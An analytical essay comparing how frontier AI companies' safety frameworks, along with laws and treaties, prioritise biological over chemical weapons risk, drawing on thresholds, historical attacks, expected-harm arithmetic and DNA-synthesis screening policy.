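# Chemical versus biological weapons risk in frontier AI safety frameworks

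## What the frameworks say about chemical and biological weapons

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how those models might help someone cause mass harm. Each framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds one. The frameworks from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all cover chemical and biological weapons, usually in a single entry and sometimes under the wider label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Even when they share an entry, biology gets more of the testing and the stricter thresholds, and OpenAI explicitly says that it puts biology first.

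The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Most thresholds for weapons depend on uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could get without it. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison, and the companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For the higher of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world whose best models are those of 2023.

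Chemical weapons poison the people they reach. Their harm depends on how much of the chemical an attacker can make and spread, and it stops growing once the chemical has dispersed or broken down. Biological weapons cause disease, and their harm depends heavily on whether the disease is transmissible. A transmissible agent, such as smallpox, can harm far more people than the attack first infects. A non-transmissible agent, such as anthrax, infects people exposed to the release and hardly ever passes from one person to another. The number of casualties from anthrax is therefore limited in much the same way as for a nerve gas, but the companies still group anthrax with smallpox because they separate chemical weapons from biological ones.

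Toxins are a borderline case between chemical and biological weapons. They are poisons that living things produce, but they do not multiply or spread, and the international treaties against biological and against chemical weapons both cover them. None of the three companies mentions toxins in its thresholds.

A company can prioritize biological over chemical weapons in which threats its framework names, which it tests its models for, which it guards against, and which it covers when it publishes test results or cases of misuse. It can do some of these without the others. For example, a company that tests only for biological weapons can still guard against both, because a filter on dangerous answers can cover chemistry even if no one has measured the model's ability in it. OpenAI's testing and safeguards differ in whether they put biology first, so the claim that "OpenAI prioritizes biology"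 is true of one but not the other.

### OpenAI

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and seems not to have replaced it. OpenAI measures every major release in three areas, which the framework calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability can become a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

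- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm clears a severity bar, the amount of damage a threat must be able to cause before the framework covers it. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
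- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can head it off.

OpenAI applies these criteria to chemical and biological weapons jointly and does not show whether chemical weapons would meet them on their own. They would easily meet the last criterion, since a chemical attack does its damage within hours. "Severe" is the hardest to meet because few chemical attacks have come near thousands of deaths, although the criterion also counts grave injuries. "Net new" is arguable too. A non-state group made and used a nerve agent in the 1990s without AI, but it had money and trained chemists, and a novice doing the same would be new.

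OpenAI has split a weapons category before. In the beta version of its framework, it tracked all four CBRN threats together. In version 2, it kept chemical and biological weapons together but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

The joint category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat (OpenAI's example is a new "CDC Class A biological agent"), or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat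 without human involvement. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Chemical weapons have equal standing with biological weapons at OpenAI's High threshold but almost none at Critical. The laboratory route to Critical covers only biological threats, so a model that could make a banned chemical weapon unaided would not meet it. The expert route might cover chemical weapons, since a "threat vector" could be chemical, but the comparison is to a biological agent and the harm OpenAI describes is millions of deaths. OpenAI describes Class A agents as having high mortality and being easy to transmit, but the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also includes anthrax and botulinum toxin, neither of which spreads between people. Taken literally, the comparison therefore includes agents whose casualties scale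 much as a chemical weapon's do.

In the fifth footnote of its framework, OpenAI explicitly ranks biological threats above chemical ones, but only for testing. It commits to building safeguards against both, and gives priority to biological evaluations because of "the higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones". It will use those evaluations as indicators for High and Critical in the whole category.

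If biological weapons can kill more people, that is a reason to spend scarce testing effort on biology, but not a reason to think that a biology test measures skill in chemistry. Biology results would have to be a sound proxy for the level of chemical risk, and OpenAI offers no argument in the footnote that they are. The main possible error is missing a chemical risk. A model that scores high in biology gets the chemical safeguards as well as the biological ones, whether or not it needs them. But a model that was strong in chemistry and middling in biology could stay below High, and nothing in the category's main tests would flag it.

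In practice, descriptions of the joint threshold can omit chemical weapons. OpenAI treated *ChatGPT agent* as High in the joint chemical and biological category as a precaution. In the product's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), the company described the threshold as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". This may just be shorthand, but it is what one would expect when biology tests determine the classification.

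In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The older framework stays in use. The new one sets a far lower severity bar, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also brings back the full CBRN label. But its Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat the older framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and OpenAI again puts biological evaluations first, citing severity. Keeping the same thresholds and testing priority fits awkwardly with the lower bar, because a chemical attack that could never kill thousands might well kill more than 50 people. The new framework therefore covers chemical threats that the older one could ignore.

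### Anthropic

Anthropic's current framework appears to be version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With only the best models of 2023, this team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to take a new agent from design to release.

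Both thresholds name chemical weapons, but the word "chemical" adds very little to CB-2, because a footnote restricts that threshold to weapons that could cause events "with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". COVID-19 killed millions of people, and probably no chemical weapon within reach of the team in Anthropic's own example could do comparable harm. A chemical weapon's toll grows with the quantity released, and quantities on that scale would take the industrial plant of a state, which a team with a few million dollars does not have. It would strain the text to make room for chemical weapons by counting economic and political disruption among the consequences, or by treating a long campaign of attacks as one event. A more charitable explanation for the word is that novel weapons are by definition ones nobody has seen, and Anthropic may not want to rule out a surprise.

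CB-1 has no such footnote and gives no number. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and expressly sets aside statutory definitions. If the "catastrophic damages" in CB-1 must be that severe, hardly any chemical attack would qualify under CB-1 either. If the phrase has its everyday meaning, a chemical attack that killed some hundreds of people would qualify. The joint wording makes better sense on the everyday reading, because otherwise its two mentions of chemical weapons would have no effect.

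The threshold for novel weapons used to be even higher. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat as damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its list of versions (Anthropic, 2026). The current wording, "comparable to or worse", loosens the threshold for biological weapons but makes no practical difference for chemical ones.

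An older change, Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, may have mattered more. Until then, Anthropic's CBRN thresholds included one, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That threshold suited chemical weapons because states are the actors that have made them in quantity. The rewrite dropped the radiological and nuclear part but kept chemical weapons in the title. It left no threshold aimed specifically at programmes run by states, the attackers best able to use chemical weapons on a large scale.

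The other three senses of priority show a similar drift from joint wording to biological practice.

The newest automated evaluation for CB-2 that MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* could identify is a biology task, RNA sequence design, introduced in May 2026.

Anthropic set a goal of developing an in-house method for finding ways past its classifiers for "chemical and biological weapons", the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The method had to match everything that outside participants in its bug bounty had found. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers. The evidence offered for the joint goal therefore covers only biological weapons, although this does not mean that Anthropic has no filters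 for chemical weapons.

Reporting follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas. These include biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but there is no chemical heading. The headings alone don't show whether Anthropic had no chemical misuse to report or put it under another heading.

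The sharpest contrast is with Anthropic's proposal for legislation on frontier AI, published in June 2026, a month before version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026). The proposed duties apply to four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that slip out of human control, and the automation of research and development. Anthropic explains that these are the risks where harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term. The list omits chemical weapons, and Anthropic does not discuss why. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a later essay on legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also uses cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse.

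Anthropic's proposal would require a developer to test for each listed risk, publish a summary of the results, report on the remaining danger at least every six months, and submit to an outside evaluator. None of this would apply to chemical weapons, because the list includes biological weapons but not chemical ones. Anthropic does expect the list to change, and its definition of catastrophic risk follows California law, which includes chemical weapons. But the proposal would also let a sufficiently strong federal law displace state law within specified functions, including catastrophic-risk testing. If Congress adopted the proposal as written and used that power, chemical weapons could lose the legal coverage they have today, though Anthropic probably doesn't intend this.

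### Google DeepMind

Google, by contrast, has widened its framework's coverage. The first version, from May 2024, had a biosecurity domain but nothing on chemical weapons. Its thresholds applied to models that could help amateurs develop known biological threats or experts develop new ones. Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced biosecurity with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and set the threshold at help towards a mass-casualty event of any of the four kinds. Over the following year, Google kept all four while OpenAI and Anthropic cut their CBRN categories down to chemical and biological weapons.

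Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, has one Critical Capability Level (Google's term for a threshold for severe harm) for CBRN. A model reaches it by giving attackers with low to medium resources uplift in Google's reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google does not quantify "severe" or publish the scenarios alongside the definition, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involves chemical weapons.

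The same version introduced a lower threshold, the CBRN Tracked Capability Level, which applies where uplift creates a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". This is the only company threshold that seems designed to fit most chemical attacks, as well as attacks with anthrax-like agents, neither of which could cause a pandemic. This is an inference from the wording, since Google does not say that it had chemical weapons in mind.

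The lower level carries lighter requirements. Before releasing the model to outsiders, Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and have an internal governance body accept it. At the Critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and it recommends a specified standard of security against theft of the model. For the lower level, it specifies neither of these and sets no "alert threshold", the early-warning line it places a little before each Critical level. If Google's scenarios do place chemical weapons mainly at the lower level, the framework covers them less strictly than biological weapons because it ranks risks by expected harm, though it never states that biology comes first.

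### The law, and the texts side by side

Lawmakers have mostly declined to rank chemical and biological weapons against each other. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model could do so is by providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Including serious injuries matters for chemical weapons because chemical attacks tend to injure many more people than they kill. OpenAI's summary of its own threshold under this law includes only the deaths.

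The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists CBRN among four systemic risks that the companies signing it must assess. They must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The Code gives no casualty figure for CBRN. Signatories have to consider chemical weapons, but they have considerable discretion over how thoroughly to test for them.

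The companies have also done more joint work on biology than on chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong, has drawn up a biosafety threshold but seems to have no chemical equivalent.

| Text | Chemical weapons named? | Severity bar | Is biology put first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes at High; barely at Critical | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, in testing |
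| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes, within CBRN | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Yes, in testing |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Yes, in both thresholds | CB-1: "catastrophic", no figure; CB-2: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Not stated; in effect at CB-2 |
| Anthropic, proposal for legislation, June 2026 | No | In line with SB 53 | Yes, in naming |
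| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Yes, within CBRN | "Severe" and "significant", no figures | Not stated |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | No figure | No |

The thresholds in the third column differ by several orders of magnitude, so a chemical attack that killed 500 people would meet some and not others. Its death toll would be ten times California's SB 53 threshold but far below CB-2's. The deaths alone would not meet OpenAI's older threshold, though counting the gravely injured might. Anthropic's proposal sets a low threshold, in line with SB 53, but still leaves out chemical weapons, so the number of deaths cannot by itself explain the omission. Anthropic would need one of its other two grounds, that chemical harm is easier to reverse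 or that AI is less likely to enable it soon.

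## The argument from the number of deaths

OpenAI and Anthropic give much the same reason for starting with biology, which is that a biological weapon could kill far more people than a chemical one.

1. A pathogen that spreads from person to person can kill millions of people.
2. A chemical weapon harms only the people the chemical reaches, so the quantity released limits the number of deaths.
3. Companies cannot test for everything, and should put their effort where the expected harm is greatest. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.
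4. So biology should come first.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, that chemical attacks are not so much likelier than pandemics that they make up for killing fewer people.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond the first target, which makes it "qualitatively different from weapons with more local effects". Anthropic adds that laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA have become cheaper and easier to get, so a shortage of materials holds attackers back less than it used to. Even so, it counts biological risk from AI among "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios, and it admits in a footnote that its staff debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan,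 the company's chief science officer, explained the worry with the examples of something like COVID and a more dangerous flu, both of which spread from person to person.

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, biosecurity researchers Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about testing. They want evaluations to look first for abilities that could lead, by accident or on purpose, to a human pandemic or something similar in animals or plants. They consider it infeasible to test a model for every possible biological misuse, however small the consequences, and think that trying would hold back too much science. They also point out that there may be little chance to stop a large outbreak once it has begun.

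Pannu and colleagues mostly compare one biological risk with another and hardly discuss chemical weapons. Their argument is a good reason to rank smallpox above anthrax, but ranking biology above chemistry requires a further step that they do not take.

### Past attacks and disasters

The claim that a pathogen can kill millions is the easiest to check. The World Health Organization's yearly report, *World Health Statistics 2026*, puts reported deaths from COVID-19 at 7.0 million for 2020 to 2023. It estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths above what earlier trends would have predicted, at 22.1 million. The larger figure includes unreported COVID-19 deaths and people who died because health care broke down. COVID-19 was not a weapons attack, so it is evidence of how far a pathogen can spread but not of how easily an attacker could start a pandemic.

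Chemical attacks have killed far fewer people than major pandemics. In March 1988, Iraq, a state with an air force and a stockpile of chemical weapons, attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with them and killed a number of people usually estimated at 3,200 to 5,000. Arias (2019), then head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, called it the most lethal use of chemical weapons against civilians in history.

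The industrial accident at Bhopal, India, probably killed more people than the Halabja attack. In December 1984, more than 40 tons of toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant at night, when most of the city's million residents were asleep. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), at least 3,800 people died immediately, estimates for the first few days run as high as 10,000, and another 15,000 to 20,000 people reportedly died early over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a later study of survivors' children, gives a total of up to 30,000 deaths. A chemical release can therefore meet OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths. But this one took 40 tons of gas beside a crowded slum, with the plant's safety systems out of action, and the pandemic caused more than 700 times as many excess deaths as the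 highest estimate for Bhopal.

Attackers without a state behind them have killed far fewer people. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Matsumoto attack killed eight people and injured more than 140, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). The Tokyo attack sickened more than 6,000 people and killed 13, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020.

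The number of people injured in Tokyo depends on who counts as injured. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* (2020) gives the Japanese government's figure of more than 5,800, the number of victims who received benefit payments. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024), part of a US report on chemical terrorism, records that 3,227 people went to hospital and 493 were admitted. Many of those who sought help were frightened but had not been poisoned.

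Aum was also far better equipped than most terrorist groups. It had chemists with advanced degrees and a purpose-built laboratory, and the National Academies describe its nerve agent production as ordinarily requiring state backing. Despite these resources, its two sarin attacks killed 22 people.

Its biological programme did worse and seems to have harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it the most extensive biological weapons programme by any non-state group known at the time. The cult worked seriously on two agents, anthrax and botulinum toxin, and released large amounts of material around Tokyo, but it probably never had a harmful strain of either. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and stayed well. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

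Bleek warns against generalizing from one very odd cult. Aum's failure is also only indirect evidence about pandemics, because neither agent spreads from person to person. But it does suggest that living organisms are hard for beginners to work with. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that trained people can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, while biology takes a hands-on feel for growing bacteria.

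The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed only five people and sickened 17, according to the US Justice Department when it closed its investigation in 2010.

If companies ranked threats by how many people terrorists have killed in these cases, chemical weapons would come first, with 22 deaths to five from biological weapons. The case for prioritizing biological weapons depends on the risk of a deliberate pandemic, which nobody is known to have caused. Safety frameworks should cover disasters that have not happened yet, but the historical evidence supports the claim about how many people a pandemic could kill much better than any claim about how likely an attacker is to cause one.

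### Sarin, anthrax and nuclear weapons compared

Anthrax complicates the argument because it does not spread between people, yet in theory it can kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon. The usual source for this claim is a chapter of a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology at the time. The chapter, *Assessing the Risks*, compares the deaths from a single aircraft releasing either a tonne of sarin or 100 kg of anthrax over a city.

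| Weapon | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Sarin, 1,000 kg | 300 to 8,000, depending on the weather |
| Anthrax, 100 kg | 130,000 to 3 million, depending on the weather |
| Atomic bomb, about the size of Hiroshima's | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb, one megaton | 570,000 to 1.9 million |

Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2016) reproduces only the middle of the three weather scenarios, in which sarin kills 400 to 800 people and anthrax kills 420,000 to 1.4 million. Anthrax kills more than 10,000 times as many people per kilogram. So the quantity released limits the deaths from both weapons, but the limit is far higher for anthrax.

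These figures are close to a worst case. They assume very efficient delivery over an unprotected city, and the Office of Technology Assessment calls its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". Aum sprayed far more than 100 kg of what it hoped was anthrax and killed no one. The difference between three million deaths and none depends on having the right strain and being able to spread it, and a state is much more likely to manage both than a cult or a lone attacker. The 1993 comparison is therefore a reason to worry about anthrax in a capable weapons programme, but it is much weaker evidence of the risk from the novices in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1.

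The Office of Technology Assessment also notes that if a state used a contagious weapon, the epidemic might spread further than the state wants and bring sanctions or retaliation. A terrorist in hiding might not care. If so, these risks give states more reason than terrorists to avoid transmissible weapons, although states are more able to make them.

### A worked example

A small calculation helps show how much the argument depends on the death toll. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

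Suppose AI adds a 1 in 100 chance each year of a chemical attack that kills 100 people. That is one expected death a year. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million. That is 100 expected deaths a year, even though the chemical attack is 1,000 times more likely.

The pandemic kills 100,000 times as many people as the chemical attack, so the attack would have to be 100,000 times as likely to cause the same number of expected deaths. With these numbers, AI would have to be certain to cause such an attack every year. Even if the chance of the pandemic were a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million, its expected deaths would match those of the chemical attack. The estimates can therefore be quite far off without changing the ranking.

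Now replace the pandemic with a biological attack that does not spread and kills 500 people.

| Illustrative scenario | Yearly chance added by AI | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| Non-transmissible biological attack | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 0.005 |

If this attack were as likely as the pandemic, it would cause one two-hundredth of the expected deaths of the chemical attack. That comparison is a little unfair, because an attack of this size is probably easier to carry out than a pandemic. But its probability would have to rise to 1 in 500 to match the chemical attack's expected deaths. The argument doesn't justify giving it a higher priority than a chemical attack merely because it uses a bacterium.

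So the argument favours giving priority to transmissible agents, not to biology as a whole. The exception is anthrax on the scale of the 1993 comparison. An attack that killed a million people would match the expected deaths from the chemical attack in the example even at odds of one in a million, but the attacker would need something like a state's ability to deliver it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold fits this reasoning well because it requires consequences like those of COVID-19, whatever the weapon. A policy of testing biology first fits only to the extent that the tests cover agents that could kill on that scale. The danger of pandemics is not a reason to test whether a model can help with small anthrax attacks.

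Even a ratio of 100 to 1 does not mean that chemistry deserves no effort. The next hour of testing should go where it would prevent the most harm. A company that has run dozens of biology tests may learn little from another, but could learn a lot from its first serious chemistry test. Pannu and colleagues worry that testing for every conceivable misuse of biology is infeasible, but adding one more kind of mass-casualty weapon is a much smaller job.

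### The case for likelier attacks

In the TIME article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) say they think the companies have the balance wrong. They welcome the attention to pandemics, but argue that the field focuses too narrowly on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects more probable threats. They want separate tests for those threats and worry that AI could help attackers evade export controls. Their other objections concern likelihood, the kind of attacker, and early warning.

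They argue that chemical weapons, explosives and non-transmissible biological agents could still kill many people and devastate communities, and the historical cases support them on which attacks are likelier. The ranking still holds, because expected harm already accounts for likelihood and the worked example assumed that the chemical attack was far more likely. Counting injuries doesn't close the gap either. Even if all 6,000 people sickened in Tokyo had died, the toll would be under a thousandth of the reported deaths from COVID-19. The objection is a much stronger argument against doing almost nothing about the most likely attacks than against ranking pandemics first.

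The point about attackers is that a focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". States matter more for chemical weapons than for most threats because they can make and use quantities that no small group could make, as the attack on Halabja showed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, and adds that frontier models could speed these up. Yet Anthropic dropped its only threshold aimed at state programmes in February 2026, the month the TIME article appeared.

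Hersman and Nelson overstate this a little, because Anthropic's current CB-2 example is a well-funded team rather than a lone terrorist. It is also unclear whether their point makes chemical weapons a greater concern relative to biological ones. A state already employs chemists, so a model may add less to its chemical programme than to a novice's. Paying more attention to states would also raise concern about anthrax as well as nerve agents, given what the 1993 comparison implies about efficient delivery. Aum was an organized group with money and trained staff, which places it between novices and rare experts, and a framework that considers only those two kinds of attacker could easily miss a similar group.

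Their last objection is that an attacker who asks AI for help with chemical weapons or explosives could be practising for a later biological attack. If so, companies that ignore chemical misuse will miss warnings of the pandemic they fear most. The idea is appealing because it would give even someone who cared only about pandemics a reason to watch for chemical misuse.

Aum went roughly the other way, though, starting with biological weapons in 1990. According to Bleek, it pursued chemical weapons in parallel and eventually as a substitute for the biological ones that kept failing. Its failed biological attacks could have warned the police about sarin. When the cult sprayed its supposed anthrax from one of its buildings, neighbours complained of a foul smell and the police took samples, but they did not test them until after the Tokyo attack. According to the National Academies, investigators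 also found traces of sarin near a cult building months before Tokyo, along with evidence that Aum had bought large amounts of the chemicals needed to make it. The authorities held back, largely because Japanese law protected religious groups from investigation.

The best-known case does not support the order that Hersman and Nelson describe, but a weaker version of their claim holds up well. A group that wants mass casualties may try several weapons, so interest in one is a reason to look for the others. For an AI company, this is mainly an argument for monitoring what users ask about chemical weapons and acting on it. It is a weaker argument for measuring how good a model is at chemistry, because a suspicious request is a warning whether or not the model can answer it.

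### How far to trust very small probabilities

A defender of the ranking can grant most of this and reply that pandemics still account for more expected deaths, even if nobody knows how likely they are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI adds nothing to the risk of a pandemic and a 10% chance that it adds the 1 in 100,000 from the worked example. The average added risk is then 1 in a million a year, or 10 expected deaths, which is still ten times the figure for the chemical attack. Being very unsure about the risk doesn't justify treating it as zero. Waiting for better evidence could also be a terrible policy, because that evidence might come only from an actual pandemic.

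Almost nothing could show such an estimate to be wrong. If AI adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic each year, the chance of getting through a century without a pandemic from this cause is 99.9%, compared with 99.999% if it adds 1 in 10 million. A hundred years without such a pandemic would barely help distinguish the two estimates, yet in the example the first makes the pandemic risk 100 times as large as the chemical one, while the second makes it no larger. The same method would also put almost any imagined catastrophe at the top of the list if the assumed death toll were large enough. Estimates for chemical attacks are shaky too, but people can check them against arrests, failed plots and actual attacks.

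This weakens any claim to know that the ratio is 100 to 1 rather than 2 to 1, and the case for spending almost everything on biology depends on a large ratio. The reply could still be right. COVID-19 is real evidence for the size of the harm, which an imagined catastrophe lacks, and a company has to act on some estimate.

Tests of the models help only a little. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2. Some added risk from known weapons is therefore hard to dismiss, though the judgement covers chemical and biological weapons together. Turning it into a yearly chance of a pandemic or a nerve-agent attack would still require guessing how many people want to cause one and how many of them could do the parts that a model can't do for them.

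## The argument from existing controls

Existing controls give a reason to put biology first, apart from death tolls. An attacker needs materials as well as knowledge, and governments control the materials for chemical weapons more tightly than those for biological ones. The treaty banning chemical weapons has its own inspectors, and many countries restrict trade in precursors, the chemicals used to make more dangerous ones. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and rules on buying synthetic DNA are new and patchy. If outside controls already stop most chemical attackers, a safeguard inside an AI model will stop only a few more, whereas in biology it may be the main obstacle left.

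OpenAI's footnote mentions only severity, not this argument. But the argument could justify the ranking even to someone who distrusts reasoning based on very small probabilities of a pandemic. It works only if the chemical controls really are stronger, if they restrict the people an AI model would help, and if they still work once those people have expert advice.

### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and nearly every country belongs to it. It sorts the chemicals of most concern, including precursors, into three lists called schedules. Members must declare the facilities that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023, as Chaudhry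 and Klein (2024) note in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Future of Life Institute.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains a similar ban but set up no inspectorate, so no standing body visits laboratories to check the information members exchange about them. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The OPCW also has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board, whereas the biological treaty had only reached the trial stage in 2024, when IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts to Trieste to test what such a body might do.

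Inspections don't prevent every treaty violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and outsiders learned the programme's scale only from defectors. Inspections would make a programme that large much harder to hide.

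### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The difference is smaller in what people can buy. Biology's closest equivalent to a chemical precursor is synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order and which a skilled laboratory can use to build some viruses. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. American companies began doing this voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from scratch, and describe what followed as a series of reactive steps.

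In 2024 the White House made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. A year later a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the US government's ASPR. The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026.

The new policy is much tougher, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.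 The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is a serious gap if the worry is a lone attacker. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, reports other gaps identified by biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that shorter orders escape screening, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

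Only Congress can require every supplier of synthetic nucleic acids to screen its orders, and bills were pending in both chambers in November 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one Senate proposal that would apply to every supplier selling to US customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a screening law. They evidently agree that controls on biology outside AI companies are too weak.

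Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024, and in August 2026 its government was planning tighter controls on gene synthesis, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026). The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which does not seem to have become law yet. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the US market.

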